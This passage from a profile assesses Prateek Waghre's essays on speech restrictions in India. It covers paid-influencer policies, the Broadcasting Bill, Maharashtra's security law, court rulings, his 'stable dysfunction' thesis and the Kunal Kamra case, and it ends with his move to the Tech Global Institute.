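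The "carrots" in the first June essay were payments. Several state governments, run by different parties, had published policies for paying influencers to publicise their programmes. Most of the policies did not require influencers to disclose the payments, and many let officials cancel an arrangement over "objectionable" posts. The national government had also announced a billion-dollar fund for creators. Waghre expected creators to avoid criticising policy to keep a contract or remain eligible for one. His prediction is plausible, but he named no creator who had changed what they said for this reason.

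He saw a more direct threat in the Broadcasting Services (Regulation) Bill, a proposal to put satellite and internet broadcasting under a single law. Waghre argued that it was meant to police individual creators, and that such oversight did not suit an industry of about four million people. An industry body had already asked influencers, in a voluntary code, to foster positive conversations. He called the body a capitulation to the bill's vision, and noted that politicians use similar language to dismiss critics.

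By September, he was arguing that the institutions meant to restrain the executive often helped it. The main legislative example in *India's Courts and Legislature Fail to Rein in Speech Crackdown* (2025) is a public security bill that the state of Maharashtra passed in July. Its supporters said it targeted "urban naxalism", a political label with no legal definition that links city activists to Maoist insurgents. The bill defines "unlawful activity" to include spoken or written words, signs and images that "tend to interfere" with public order or that encourage disobedience to established law. It sets prison terms of up to seven years.

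Nearly 80 civil society organisations sent 18 objections to the joint committee of 26 legislators that examined the bill. The committee raised the rank of the police officers who could investigate and removed "individuals" from the bill's title, but left the word in the definition of unlawful activity. A person who urges others to break a law they consider unjust could still fall under that definition. The definition is the best evidence in the essay because the text itself shows how broad it is, regardless of how the police have used it.

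His criticism of the courts was more qualified. He acknowledged that judges had given everyone he discussed some relief, if only temporary, but had also scolded them or invited the government to write new rules. The cartoonist Hemant Malviya, who was seeking protection from arrest over a cartoon of Modi, had to apologise and delete it. In August 2025, in a case about jokes mocking disabled people, the Supreme Court asked the government to regulate influencers' speech. Waghre expected any resulting rules to reach well beyond such jokes, given the history of the Broadcasting Bill. The Karnataka High Court's ruling against X, 20 days after the essay appeared, fits his account, but the Bombay High Court's decision against the fact-checking amendment does not. His own description of the judiciary as "unreliable and inconsistent" fits the record better than the essay's headline.

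### "Stable dysfunction" and the Streisand effect

Waghre calls the overall pattern "stable dysfunction". Each episode looks unremarkable beside the ones before it, so it disappears from the news within days, while conditions keep getting worse for everyone, including, he argues, the governing party's supporters. The phrase is a little confusing because "stable", on his account, describes the public's reaction rather than the conditions.

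He supported this with two surveys, which he called indicative. In one, by the Future of Free Speech, about 55% of Indian respondents supported government restrictions on speech critical of their religion, and about 37% supported restrictions on criticism of government policy. In the other, by the Pew Research Center, more Indians believed they had freedoms such as a free press than considered those freedoms important. The surveys help explain why there is little public protest, but showing that conditions are deteriorating would require a consistent count of prosecutions and blocks over several years. Waghre tracks such cases from news reports, but only sporadically, by his own description.

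Waghre proposed that repeated censorship would, over time, reduce open criticism of the state and its supporters by showing that they are able and willing to punish people. He accepted that a single attempt to hide something can draw attention to it. This is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over a photograph of her house and made it famous.

The case of Kunal Kamra is a test of both ideas. In March 2025 Kamra uploaded a comedy special in which he implied that Eknath Shinde, a deputy chief minister of Maharashtra, was a traitor. Members of Shinde's party wrecked the Mumbai studio where Kamra had recorded it. The city then demolished parts of the building that it called illegal, and the police summoned members of the audience. Nobody appears to have tried to remove the video, which stayed on YouTube and attracted more attention. The studio said it would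 close until it could host free expression without endangering its people and property, although it later considered reopening.

Kamra was not deterred, and his petition against Sahyog was among the cases the Supreme Court paused in 2026. The pressure worked better on the people around him, who had as much to lose as he did but less to gain from his jokes. Waghre also reported that, after a separate controversy over the comedy show India's Got Latent, creators were censoring themselves and consulting lawyers, and brands were checking creators' backgrounds. So the two effects can occur together, with a particular joke reaching a larger audience and fewer places willing to host the next one.

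This makes his hypothesis plausible but does not prove it. He said that very few Indian comedians still do political material, but he gave no figures, and some may have stopped because other subjects sell better. Deterrence is also hard to measure because there is no record of the jokes comedians decided not to tell. Counting political shows, or the venues that accept them, before and after an attack like the one in Mumbai would test the hypothesis better.

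The hypothesis also differs from Waghre's 2019 view that internet shutdowns would become less effective with repeated use. The two views can be reconciled because a shutdown affects everyone in an area, so people can look for ways around it together. A prosecution or a wrecked studio affects a few people severely, and others can avoid the same treatment by keeping quiet.

### The Tech Global Institute

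In July 2025 Waghre joined the Tech Global Institute as Head of Programs and Partnerships. The Oxford Internet Institute describes it as a non-profit that works for equity in how technology is designed and governed for the Global South. Its founder and executive director, Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, previously ran public policy for Bangladesh at Meta. Its head of research, Shahzeb Mahmood, studies platform accountability, cyber intrusion technologies and competition law, according to Tech Policy Press. Waghre had covered platform accountability and competition law at Takshashila.

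The post widened his field from India to a group of countries that often have less influence over large technology companies. Judging by its title, it also involves running projects and working with other organisations more than writing. Tech Policy Press still described him as a fellow in September 2025, so the two roles probably overlapped. His essay that month listed only the fellowship as his affiliation, so its criticism of India's courts and legislatures is best read as his own view, not the institute's.
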